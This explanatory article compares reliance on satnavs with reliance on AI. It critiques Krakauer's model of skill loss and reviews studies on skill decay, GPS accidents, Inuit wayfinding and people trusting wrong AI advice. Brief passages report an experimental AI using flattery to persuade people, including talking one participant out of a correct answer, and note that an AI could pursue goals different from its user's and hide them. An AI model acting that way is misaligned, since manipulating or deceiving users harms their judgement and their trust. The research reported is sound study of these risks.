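| Paper map | Evidence before the AI's answer | Usually better knowledge of the place than with a satnav | No better than seeing the answer first | Navigation: mostly straight afterwards. AI: about eight days later |
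| Quizzes, help on request or fading directions | Chatbot that unlocks after a struggle | Little evidence | 5.1 out of 8, against 4.0 with constant access and 5.3 without AI | AI: same session |

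## Why might a map teach what a satnav does not, and which does AI resemble?

A map may teach more because it shows how the streets fit together and lets travellers choose the route, while a satnav gives only the next turn. AI can resemble either, depending on whether people work through its answer or just accept it. In July 2026, Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, built both ideas into a mathematical model of how people gain and lose skills as they use tools. The model gives a reason to teach a skill before introducing the tool. But its numbers come from settings he chose rather than measurements of people, and it partly assumes that satnavs do harm.

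### Competence and reliance

Krakauer calls tools complementary if they leave people competent without them, and competitive if they leave people dependent. He drew the same distinction in an earlier essay for Nautilus, *Will AI Harm Us?* One of his complementary tools was the abacus, which expert users can do without because they calculate on an imagined one. He classed mechanical calculators and car satnavs as competitive.

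The model has four main quantities, each between 0 and 1. Competence (C) is how well someone performs a task unaided. Reliance (R) is the chance that she hands a given step of the task to the tool. Availability (A) is how easily she can access the tool. Transparency (T) is the share of the tool's working that she could reconstruct in her head. Krakauer puts a map's transparency close to 1 and a satnav's much lower.

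The first equation describes how competence changes over time:

Rate of change of C = r(1 − R)(T − C) − μRC

The first part is learning, which comes only from the steps people do themselves (1 − R). It slows as competence approaches T, so people can't learn more from a tool than it lets them reconstruct. The second part is loss, which comes from the steps they hand over. Krakauer sets the rate of learning, r, to 1 and the rate of loss, μ, to 1.2.

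The second equation describes how reliance changes:

Rate of change of R = βA × S(C) × (1 − R) − [α(1 − A) + ε]R

The first part represents people's attraction to the tool. It is stronger when the tool is easy to get at, and it depends on S(C), which rises sharply from about 0.05 when competence is 0.75 to about 0.95 when competence is 0.25. People are therefore hardly tempted while they are good at the task and strongly tempted once they are bad at it. The second part represents people giving the tool up, mostly when it isn't available. Krakauer sets β at 3, α at 1 and ε, a small tendency to stop using any tool, at 0.1.

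The first equation represents the effect of too little practice, and the second represents weak navigators' greater use of satnavs, so the model contains the cycle that Topete and colleagues describe. Krakauer gives the example of airline pilots, who have few chances to fly by hand, lose confidence and then prefer the autopilot.

### Two people with the same tool

In Krakauer's example, where availability is 0.6 and the tool is perfectly transparent (T = 1), the equations have three points at which competence and reliance both stop changing.

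| Competence | Steps handed to the tool | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 1% | Returns to the same point |
| 0.67 | about 29% | Moves away, towards one of the other two |
| 0.19 | about 78% | Returns to the same point |

In the bottom row, people do 22% of the steps themselves, which adds 0.22 × (1 − 0.19), or about 0.18, to their competence in each unit of time. The steps they hand over take away 1.2 × 0.78 × 0.19, also about 0.18, so their competence stays low, at about 0.19.

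Suppose Ana learned arithmetic at school and then got a calculator, while Ben had the calculator first. If both now have it at an availability of 0.6, Ana settles near 0.99 and Ben near 0.19. Their present circumstances are the same, so the difference would come from whether they learned arithmetic before getting the calculator.

Between availabilities of 0.38 and 0.87, a person's final skill depends on her starting skill. Above 0.87 the competent state no longer exists, and even Ana's skill declines to about 0.07. Cutting availability back to 0.6 wouldn't restore it, because the dependent state is also stable there. She recovers only if availability falls below 0.38, where the dependent state disappears. Such a lag between reversing a cause and reversing its effect is called hysteresis.

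Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before allowing calculators, and programming before allowing coding agents. He predicts that if one class learns a skill before getting a tool and another gets the tool first, there will be a lasting difference in their skills, even once both have the tool. The prediction is testable, but classroom research on calculators, which mostly found benefits, offers it little support so far.

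He also writes that recovery takes "far more than simply abstaining from tool use", but his equations contradict this. In the model, if availability is zero, reliance dies away and competence climbs back to the ceiling, whatever the person's history, while cutting back halfway fails.

### Where the map, the satnav and the chatbot belong

To place real tools in the model, Krakauer gives each a transparency value, then reduces it according to how much a person would have to hold in mind to work without the tool. He measures this in "blocks" and compares it with a learning budget of 1,000 blocks. If the reduced value is below 0.5, he assumes that the user learns nothing from the tool.

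| Tool | Transparency | Blocks to learn | Ceiling on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.93 | 120 | 0.83 |
| Language model, answer reconstructed and checked | 0.90 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Satnav | 0.25 | 150 | 0.22 |
| Language model, answer accepted | 0.90 | 500 million | almost 0 |

People can learn only a little from a satnav because it doesn't show how it works out a route. A language model can show its steps, so a student who reconstructs a proof it wrote learns a method of manageable size. If she just copies the proof, she learns nothing she can use on her own.

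The distinction is sensible, and it fits the experiments in which people who asked an AI for explanations did better unaided than people who asked for answers. But the figures are Krakauer's own estimates, and the 500 million is hard to justify. To manage without the AI, a student who copies a proof needs the same 200 blocks as a student who worked through it, not the entire language model. The first equation already includes a penalty for handing over the steps.

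He also judges the two tools by different standards. He asks whether users can reconstruct how a satnav calculates a route, but only whether they can reconstruct a language model's answer, since nobody rebuilds the model itself. By the second standard, a satnav should also appear twice in the table. A driver can look over the suggested route before setting off, see that it avoids a closed bridge, and remember the reason. This is consistent with the questionnaire study by Miola's group, in which people who used a satnav to orient themselves did better on a map task.

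A separate formula in the paper calculates how much skill people keep from a tool once it is taken away. For a satnav the result is zero, the lowest value the formula can give. By this measure, a satnav at worst teaches people nothing. Only the first equation supports the claim that it erodes skill they already have.

Krakauer thinks a language model could also take over the choice of goal, which a map or satnav leaves to the traveller. In his model, if a user is unsure what she wants and the tool is better at working that out, it is fastest for the tool to decide. He calls the change irreversible because she would have to internalise the tool's way of choosing to take the decision back. That seems too strong, since someone who lets a chatbot pick her essay topic can pick the next one herself without knowing how the chatbot did it.

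### How much depends on the chosen settings

The thresholds of 0.87 and 0.38 follow from the values Krakauer gave the constants, not from observations of people. If people lost skill half as fast (μ = 0.6), the thresholds would be about 0.97 and 0.56. Availability has no unit, so we can't say whether a phone in someone's pocket counts as 0.6 or 0.95.

The steepness of the switch, S(C), matters even more. If it were half as steep, a person with a competence of 0.75 would feel about 18% of the full temptation to use the tool, compared with 5% in Krakauer's version. That may well be just as realistic, but the equations would then have only one resting point at each level of availability, so Ana and Ben would end up with the same competence and recovery would not lag. Krakauer cites evidence that people offload more when they are less able, but none that shows how sharply the temptation rises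 as ability falls.

The thresholds also apply only to a perfectly transparent tool, and he doesn't rate any real tool that highly. At an availability of 0.6, the competent state exists only if the ceiling is at least 0.89. At a ceiling of 0.83, the value he gives a map, even expert map readers would lose their skill whenever availability went above about 0.43. The paper therefore presents a map as a model of a good tool, although its own figures imply that a map is fairly harmful.

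### The evidence on how skills fade

The loss term has the most data behind it. In 1998, Arthur et al. combined 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned something and then stopped practising. The average loss ranged from almost nothing immediately after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, which would put the average person below about nine in ten of those who had just finished training. Krakauer fitted a smooth curve to this trend. On that curve, mental skills reach half of their eventual loss after about 48 days and physical skills after about 106.

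The results themselves are much less smooth. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports them by how long people had gone without practice.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.0 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.5 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 1.0 |
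| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.7 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.4 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.0 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.3 |

People seem to have lost more after ten days than after ten months, presumably because the studies tested different tasks. Half of the results cover a week or less, and only three cover more than a year, so the long end of Krakauer's curve is based on little data.

A newer meta-analysis is better on this point. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal article that followed Tatel's dissertation, covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, such as surgical procedures. People's accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for every month without practice. They lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Navigation is a more mental skill,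 so it might fade faster, but we don't have a comparable figure for it.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind wouldn't give us the loss rate in Krakauer's equation, because these studies measured people who had more or less stopped doing a task. A satnav user still travels, and the experiments on guided travellers found that they learned less than others, not that they learned nothing. But the equation treats every step a person hands over as pure loss.

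### Does transparency explain the satnav findings?

Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of his model. He calls the support for two stable states indirect and treats their existence as a prediction to test. He rates the support for the collapse threshold and the role of transparency as strong, but relies for both on Dahmani and Bohbot, whose evidence of change over time comes from 13 people. He also cites the Soho scanning experiment for a three-year decline in spatial memory, although its participants were scanned only once and none used a satnav.

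One of Krakauer's main conclusions, that an opaque tool ruins even an expert's skill, rests partly on an assumption. His calculations on transparency assume that nobody starts with more competence than the tool's ceiling, so an expert navigator who buys a satnav begins at 0.22 at most. Without that rule, the first equation gives an absurd result. If Ana starts at 0.9, the satnav's lower ceiling makes the learning part of the equation negative, so her skill would fall even when she left the satnav at home and found her own way. He explains that he considers only people who always work with tools, but most drivers make some journeys without directions.

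The limited evidence on experts gives him little support. Frequent satnav users among Morrissey's older drivers did no worse on the tests than the others, though few of them used one on most journeys. But if opaque tools do ruin every user's skill, his advice to save them until "long after competence is secure" wouldn't protect anyone.

Transparency also does not easily explain the results for satnavs that named landmarks. The one Gramann and colleagues tested still chose every turn and hid its calculations, yet drivers learned the route better from it. Krakauer could fairly reply that the drivers learned a route, not how to find one. But Ishikawa's comparison of phones with paper maps, which Krakauer uses as evidence for transparency, has the same limitation.

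That comparison has another explanation. Krakauer argues that since both groups travelled the same routes, something other than practice must account for the difference. But the map readers had to work out their own way and the phone users didn't, so the two groups had not practised equally. In his terms, the phone users had higher reliance, so by the first equation they would have learned less even if the two tools were equally transparent.

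Knowing how a satnav works wouldn't teach someone the layout of a town. A map helps because it shows that layout and the reader has to use it. *Navigating in Virtual Environments* describes an experiment by Parush and Berman in which people given lists of verbal directions did better at first, but those who learned with a map did better on pointing tasks and once the aids were gone. The same article reports mixed results overall, with verbal directions sometimes more helpful than maps. Which aid works better depends partly on the kind of test.

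### How to look for the lag in recovery

Krakauer proposes raising a tool's availability until people lose a skill, then lowering it and seeing when the skill returns. If he is right, people will perform worse at a given level of availability when it is falling than when it was rising. But any skill that changes slowly would show this pattern for a while, so to show two stable states, researchers would need to hold availability constant and see whether the gap in performance lasts.

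This test needs a transparent aid and a skill that people can learn fairly quickly, such as the route planning in Florean's map experiments, with an aid that shows a worked solution. A satnav would be unsuitable because its ceiling is so low that the equations give it only one resting point. Researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to have the aid on one problem in five, and the other half on 19 in 20. After several weeks, both groups would have it on three in five for some months. Participants would need to be free to ignore the aid when it is available, because the model is about whether they choose to use it.

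With Krakauer's settings, the model predicts that the first group would stay good at unaided problems and the second would stay bad. If people simply get better at what they practise, the two groups should gradually converge instead. The researchers could then cut the second group's access to one problem in five, where the model predicts they would catch up. They would need to test several levels in between, since there is no reason to expect the real thresholds to be 0.38 and 0.87.

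Taking the tests could give people practice and so distort the result. Tatel suggests testing some people only early, some only late and some both times, which would show how much the first test had helped. Krakauer's equations use the same learning speed for beginners and for people regaining a skill, but earlier learning may make recovery quicker. In a 1906 study that Tatel describes, Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. He and others who tried this relearned a skill in less time than they had taken to learn it. If most people are like them, someone who had a skill before relying on a tool may get it back faster than the equations predict.

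## How does reasoning differ from route-finding?

Handing over reasoning is probably riskier than handing over route-finding, because reasoning is a much broader skill, people notice their mistakes in it less often, and they need it to judge the tools they use. But it is also harder to stop practising reasoning altogether, and people can ask an AI for a lesson, which a satnav can't give. Satnavs may also not be the best comparison for AI, because calculators took over a mental skill too and seem to have done pupils little harm.

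### One skill or many

A satnav takes over one well-defined skill. Someone who follows one everywhere may get worse at finding her way, but nobody expects her to get worse at arguing or budgeting. AI can draft her emails, compare her mortgage offers and tell her whether a contract is fair, so relying on it could weaken several skills at once. In that respect, the satnav studies may understate the risk of relying on AI.

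Because people reason about so many things, using AI for some of them still leaves practice in others. A driver who turns on her satnav for every journey no longer chooses routes, but someone who has AI write her reports still reasons when she settles a quarrel between her children or works out why the boiler has stopped. She would have to use AI for nearly everything to lose as much practice at reasoning as a heavy satnav user can lose at wayfinding.

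Whether a loss in one skill spreads to others probably depends on how far people learn the skills together. The anthropologist Claudio Aporta studied Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, soon after GPS receivers arrived there in the 1990s. In *Old Routes, New Trails* (Aporta, 2003), he explains that the hunters usually travel without maps or compasses, steering by winds, tides, landmarks, animal behaviour and snowdrifts shaped by the prevailing wind. Boys learn this on hunting trips, along with how to hunt and survive, rather than as a separate subject. A young hunter who follows the arrow on a receiver therefore gets less practice at reading snow and ice, a skill he needs for more than finding his way.

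Writing an essay also gives practice at reading closely and putting an argument in order, so a student who has AI write her essays may get worse at these as well as at writing. Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The Memory Paradox*, go further and argue that critical thinking depends on knowledge people hold in their own memory. They point out that remembering that an AI can explain photosynthesis is different from knowing how plants use sunlight. They rely mainly on research into how memory works. Researchers who gave people AI and then took it away mostly tested them on the same material or the same kind of problem, so there is little direct evidence that relying on AI for one kind of reasoning weakens another.

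AI's breadth also makes it hard to know when to trust it. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which some consultants used AI. On tasks that suited it, they completed 12% more and worked 25% faster than consultants without it. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Today's models can do far more, but users still have to discover their limits. A lorry driver has only a few such limits to learn, for example that her satnav doesn't account for low bridges.

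### Finding out that you were wrong

Travellers usually discover that a route was wrong, because they don't arrive, but they may discover it late and come to harm. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, collected news reports of 158 serious incidents involving satnavs, in which 52 people died. Skiers heading for the Alpine resort of La Plagne ended up 715 km away in a town called Plagne. A Canadian couple who chose the "shortest path" through Nevada were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

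Among the incidents where the researchers could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. This is partly because people use satnavs more away from home, but visitors also have less local knowledge that could make them doubt an instruction. A woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all". About 42% of the crashes involved buildings, walls, guardrails or low bridges, compared with under 2% of crashes in American police data. Some drivers probably kept following the device when they could have seen a reason to stop.

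We can't judge from these figures how dangerous satnavs are, because newspapers favour fatal accidents and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Distraction also played a part in 21 of the roughly 45 fatal incidents, and a driver who hits a cyclist while zooming in on a map is not following a bad instruction. Lin and colleagues add that satnavs have probably saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency help.

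Lin's group could count satnav disasters because it is obvious when someone has driven into a swamp. Nobody could make a similar list of bad judgements, because many are never discovered. A manager who turns down the best candidate on an AI's advice never sees how well she would have done the job, and a patient who accepts a wrong explanation for his tiredness may simply stay tired. Some reasoning errors do show up quickly, as when code crashes or a sum doesn't match the answer in the back of the book. Research on satnavs is a better guide to relying on AI for those tasks than for hiring or diagnosis.

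In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with wrong advice by making an AI give it. They gave 1,372 people questions adapted from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out what the ball costs. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

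Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

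In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20-cent bonuses and found out at once whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%. Because the researchers combined money with feedback, we can't tell which of the two helped.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately. Participants answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for one of the options. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, always wrong or right half the time, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much people relied on it. When the researchers revealed the right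 answer after each conversation, people took the always-right AI's advice 67% of the time and the always-wrong AI's advice 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two AIs were equally persuasive.

The questions were deliberately difficult. Another group of students had got only 47% of them right, about the same as guessing, so the participants had little knowledge to check the AI against. They were like someone asking AI about an unfamiliar subject, or like Lin's stranded drivers, who were following a satnav in unfamiliar places. But expertise gives only partial protection. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read about 80% of mammograms correctly, but only 20% to 45% when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

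People who know they lack an answer can keep looking for one, but AI may make them less likely to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy. In one of its studies, 310 Americans were asked six questions, with or without the option of consulting AI, and could decline to answer any of them.

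The lack of feedback on reasoning makes it easier to follow bad advice from an AI than from a satnav, but it may also mean that people learn less by reasoning without help. Ana learns her way around town by getting lost, because she can see that she is lost. A manager who has chosen staff on instinct for 20 years, without ever finding out how the rejected candidates would have done, may have learned little. If so, the manager loses less by letting an AI choose than Ana loses by letting a satnav choose her route. This is an inference from how learning generally works, and it would be hard to test because researchers couldn't easily find out how the rejected candidates would have done either.

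### Judging the tool

Unaided skill lets people manage when a tool fails and judge what the tool suggests. The elders of Igloolik admired GPS, but they told Aporta that a receiver can break and that young people who relied on it would lose older skills. They also feared that inexperienced hunters would follow its straight-line route onto thin ice.

An elder named Alianakuluk gave the example of a search for a traveller who was overdue in a blizzard. The search party followed a man with a GPS receiver towards a place where they hoped to find the traveller. Alianakuluk realised that the straight-line GPS route would take them into ridges of broken ice and perhaps to the floe edge, where the solid ice meets open water. He caught up with the leader, took over and steered by the snowdrifts, and the party reached the place.

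On another trip, in thick fog, a GPS receiver pointed straight to Igloolik. An elder agreed about the direction but insisted on following the coast, because he expected floating ice on the direct route. The hunter who told the story thought the receiver's direction and the elder's route were both right.

Such stories can't show how often GPS misleads hunters. Several people had died or nearly died, and the community was alarmed, but Aporta and Eric Higgs, in their chapter on GPS, connect these accidents with snowmobiles as well as electronic aids. The stories do show why the elders' knowledge was useful. In both cases the receiver gave the right position, probably more precisely than any elder could have, but it had no information about the ice.

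A user's skill is clearly valuable when she makes fewer mistakes than the AI, but its value is harder to judge when the AI makes fewer. Margondai and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the person was better at the task than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, by about half a standard deviation. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by about the same amount. Most of the experiments used older, simpler AI systems than today's, but in a trial with GPT-4, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the AI's help and 74% without it, while the AI alone scored 92%.

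Suppose an AI gets one question in 100 wrong and Ana, working alone, gets one in ten wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1,000 questions would turn out like this.

| | Ana right | Ana wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 891 | 99 |
| AI wrong | 9 | 1 |

Ana and the AI disagree about 108 times, and she is right in only nine of those cases. If she always trusts herself, she makes 100 mistakes where the AI would have made ten. But if she checks again whenever they disagree, perhaps by asking a colleague, she can catch nine of the AI's ten mistakes. Her skill is still useful for deciding which answers to check, even though it is a poor way of settling who is right.

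Checking the AI this way takes a lot of work, because she has to answer all 1,000 questions herself. That may be worth doing for drug doses, but not for restaurant recommendations. If the AI were wrong only once in 10,000 questions, she would have to answer about 11,000 to catch one mistake. The calculation probably also overestimates how many mistakes she would catch, since a badly worded question may mislead both her and the AI, and people pay less attention to a tool that is rarely wrong. In one study that Margondai and colleagues cite, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

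Unaided skill is therefore likely to become less valuable as a routine check. It should keep its value for longer where the user knows something the AI doesn't, as Alianakuluk did about the ice. It also matters if the AI isn't working for the user. Jones and colleagues note that a system may pursue goals different from its user's, and a more capable system would be better at hiding this.

How much people need a backup depends on what happens when the tool fails. Aporta found that a GPS screen froze within seconds in the Arctic winter. A hunter who can't find his way without GPS may die if that happens. Most people who lose access to a chatbot can wait a few hours, but a doctor in the middle of an operation can't.

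### Asking for a lesson or an argument

A satnav gives directions even if its user wants to learn the town, but a person can ask an AI to explain, set exercises or criticise her own attempt, so the satnav studies probably exaggerate the unavoidable harm of AI. Programmers who asked an AI only about concepts understood their code much better than those who had it write everything. A language model's transparency, in Krakauer's sense, also depends on whether the user works through the answer. But people have to want to learn, and most of those given an AI for fractions mainly asked it for answers.

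Being able to hold a conversation also makes an AI more persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that people were much more likely to follow a conversational AI than a bare message saying which answer was correct. People also relied on AI advisers 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

The AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but only with people who were already very confident in their own answer. Arguments may therefore help people tell good advice from bad less than might be expected, given that it should be harder to argue for something false. In one conversation, the AI was right four times and then talked a participant out of a correct answer. A driver who doubts her satnav can look out of the window, and the satnav offers no argument. Someone who doubts an AI may ask it to explain,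 which gives it another chance to persuade them.

Users can benefit from this flexibility by asking the AI to argue the opposite case, or by giving their own answer before they see the AI's. In the experiment with imaginary city councillors, some participants who had argued only one side added arguments for the other once the chatbot became available.

### Are calculators a better comparison?

Like satnavs, calculators took over a skill that people once needed every day, yet the two meta-analyses of classroom studies found that they helped pupils with both arithmetic and problem-solving. A later review for the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, also found that calculators do not generally harm arithmetic, according to the education magazine Tes.

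One likely reason calculators differ from satnavs is that schools kept teaching arithmetic. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* says that calculators help as long as pupils also learn mental methods. The charity's review advised against daily use in primary schools but favoured freer access in secondary schools. By contrast, hardly anyone teaches adults to find their way, so someone who buys a satnav has no weekly lesson in which they must do without it.

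Lessons don't explain everything, because the Turkish pupils with a plain chatbot also had a teacher and still did worse in the exam. A calculator leaves more of the thinking to the pupil than a chatbot does. The satnav design most like a calculator is the one that plays a sound from the destination, since it gives the walker one piece of information and leaves them to do the rest.

Igloolik's research centre tried something like the calculator approach, running courses that both taught people to use GPS and revived older ways of navigating. Nobody formally evaluated the courses, but Aporta and Higgs saw evidence that they had raised interest in the traditional methods. An experiment that combined satnav use with lessons in map reading would test whether teaching can protect wayfinding as it seems to have protected arithmetic.

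Oakley and colleagues think calculators do harm as well. They argue that relying on a calculator or ChatGPT too early deprives learners of the practice at recalling facts and correcting errors that makes a skill automatic. They also note that IQ scores, which had risen for decades, levelled off or fell in several rich countries as schools used calculators and the internet more. They accept that many things influence IQ, and much else changed in those years, so the IQ trend is weak evidence against studies that tested calculators in classrooms.

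The classroom studies followed pupils still at school, so they can't show whether people who have used calculators for 30 years can still do long division. Many probably can't, though few seem to mind.

### When losing a skill is a fair trade

A tool is often worth using even if people lose a skill by relying on it. Someone who spends years learning every street in a city could have used that time for something else. Margondai and colleagues give the example of writing, which Plato feared would weaken memory. Hardly anyone now thinks that reading and writing have made people worse at thinking.

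The people who gain most are often those who were struggling. Older British drivers who did poorly on an orientation test drove more if they used a satnav. The satnav may not have caused the difference, but if it did, being able to visit their grandchildren would be worth a slightly weaker sense of direction. Anxious travellers also rely on satnavs more, and a satnav might give someone who would otherwise stay at home more practice at wayfinding, though nobody seems to have tested this.

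Igloolik's hunters found GPS valuable too. It let them get back to camp from a walrus hunt in thick fog without wasting fuel, and less experienced people could hunt with less risk of getting lost. School and work had already limited many trips to weekends, so younger hunters had less time to learn in the old way whether or not they owned a receiver.

AI also helps weaker performers most. In experiments that Margondai and colleagues review, it raised the output of new customer-support workers by about 30% or more and improved the writing of weaker writers most. Even Shaw and Nave's results can support handing over the work. If the chatbot's right answers raise people's accuracy by 25 points and its wrong answers lower it by 15, and people rely on it equally whatever its error rate, they do better with it unless it gets more than about 62% of the questions wrong. Current models rarely miss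 puzzles like these, so researchers have to instruct them to give wrong answers.

This argument for the trade considers only the effects on the person who makes the trade. Alianakuluk accepted that GPS was useful and that people were free to choose it, but he regretted that the knowledge was disappearing. Young hunters learned by travelling with older ones, so if enough people stop learning, those who still want to will have nobody to teach them. Aporta and Higgs decline to say how much such a loss matters. Offices face a similar problem if AI does the simple work that juniors used to learn from, because the seniors who check the AI today learned by doing that work.

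Ana can lose her sense of direction and still judge whether the satnav was worth it, but if she stops weighing evidence for herself, she may become less able to tell whether that was a mistake. This is a good reason to be more careful about handing over judgement than wayfinding, but it doesn't apply to every mental task. If she lets an AI format her references or add up her expenses, she can still notice that she misses the skill and decide to relearn it.
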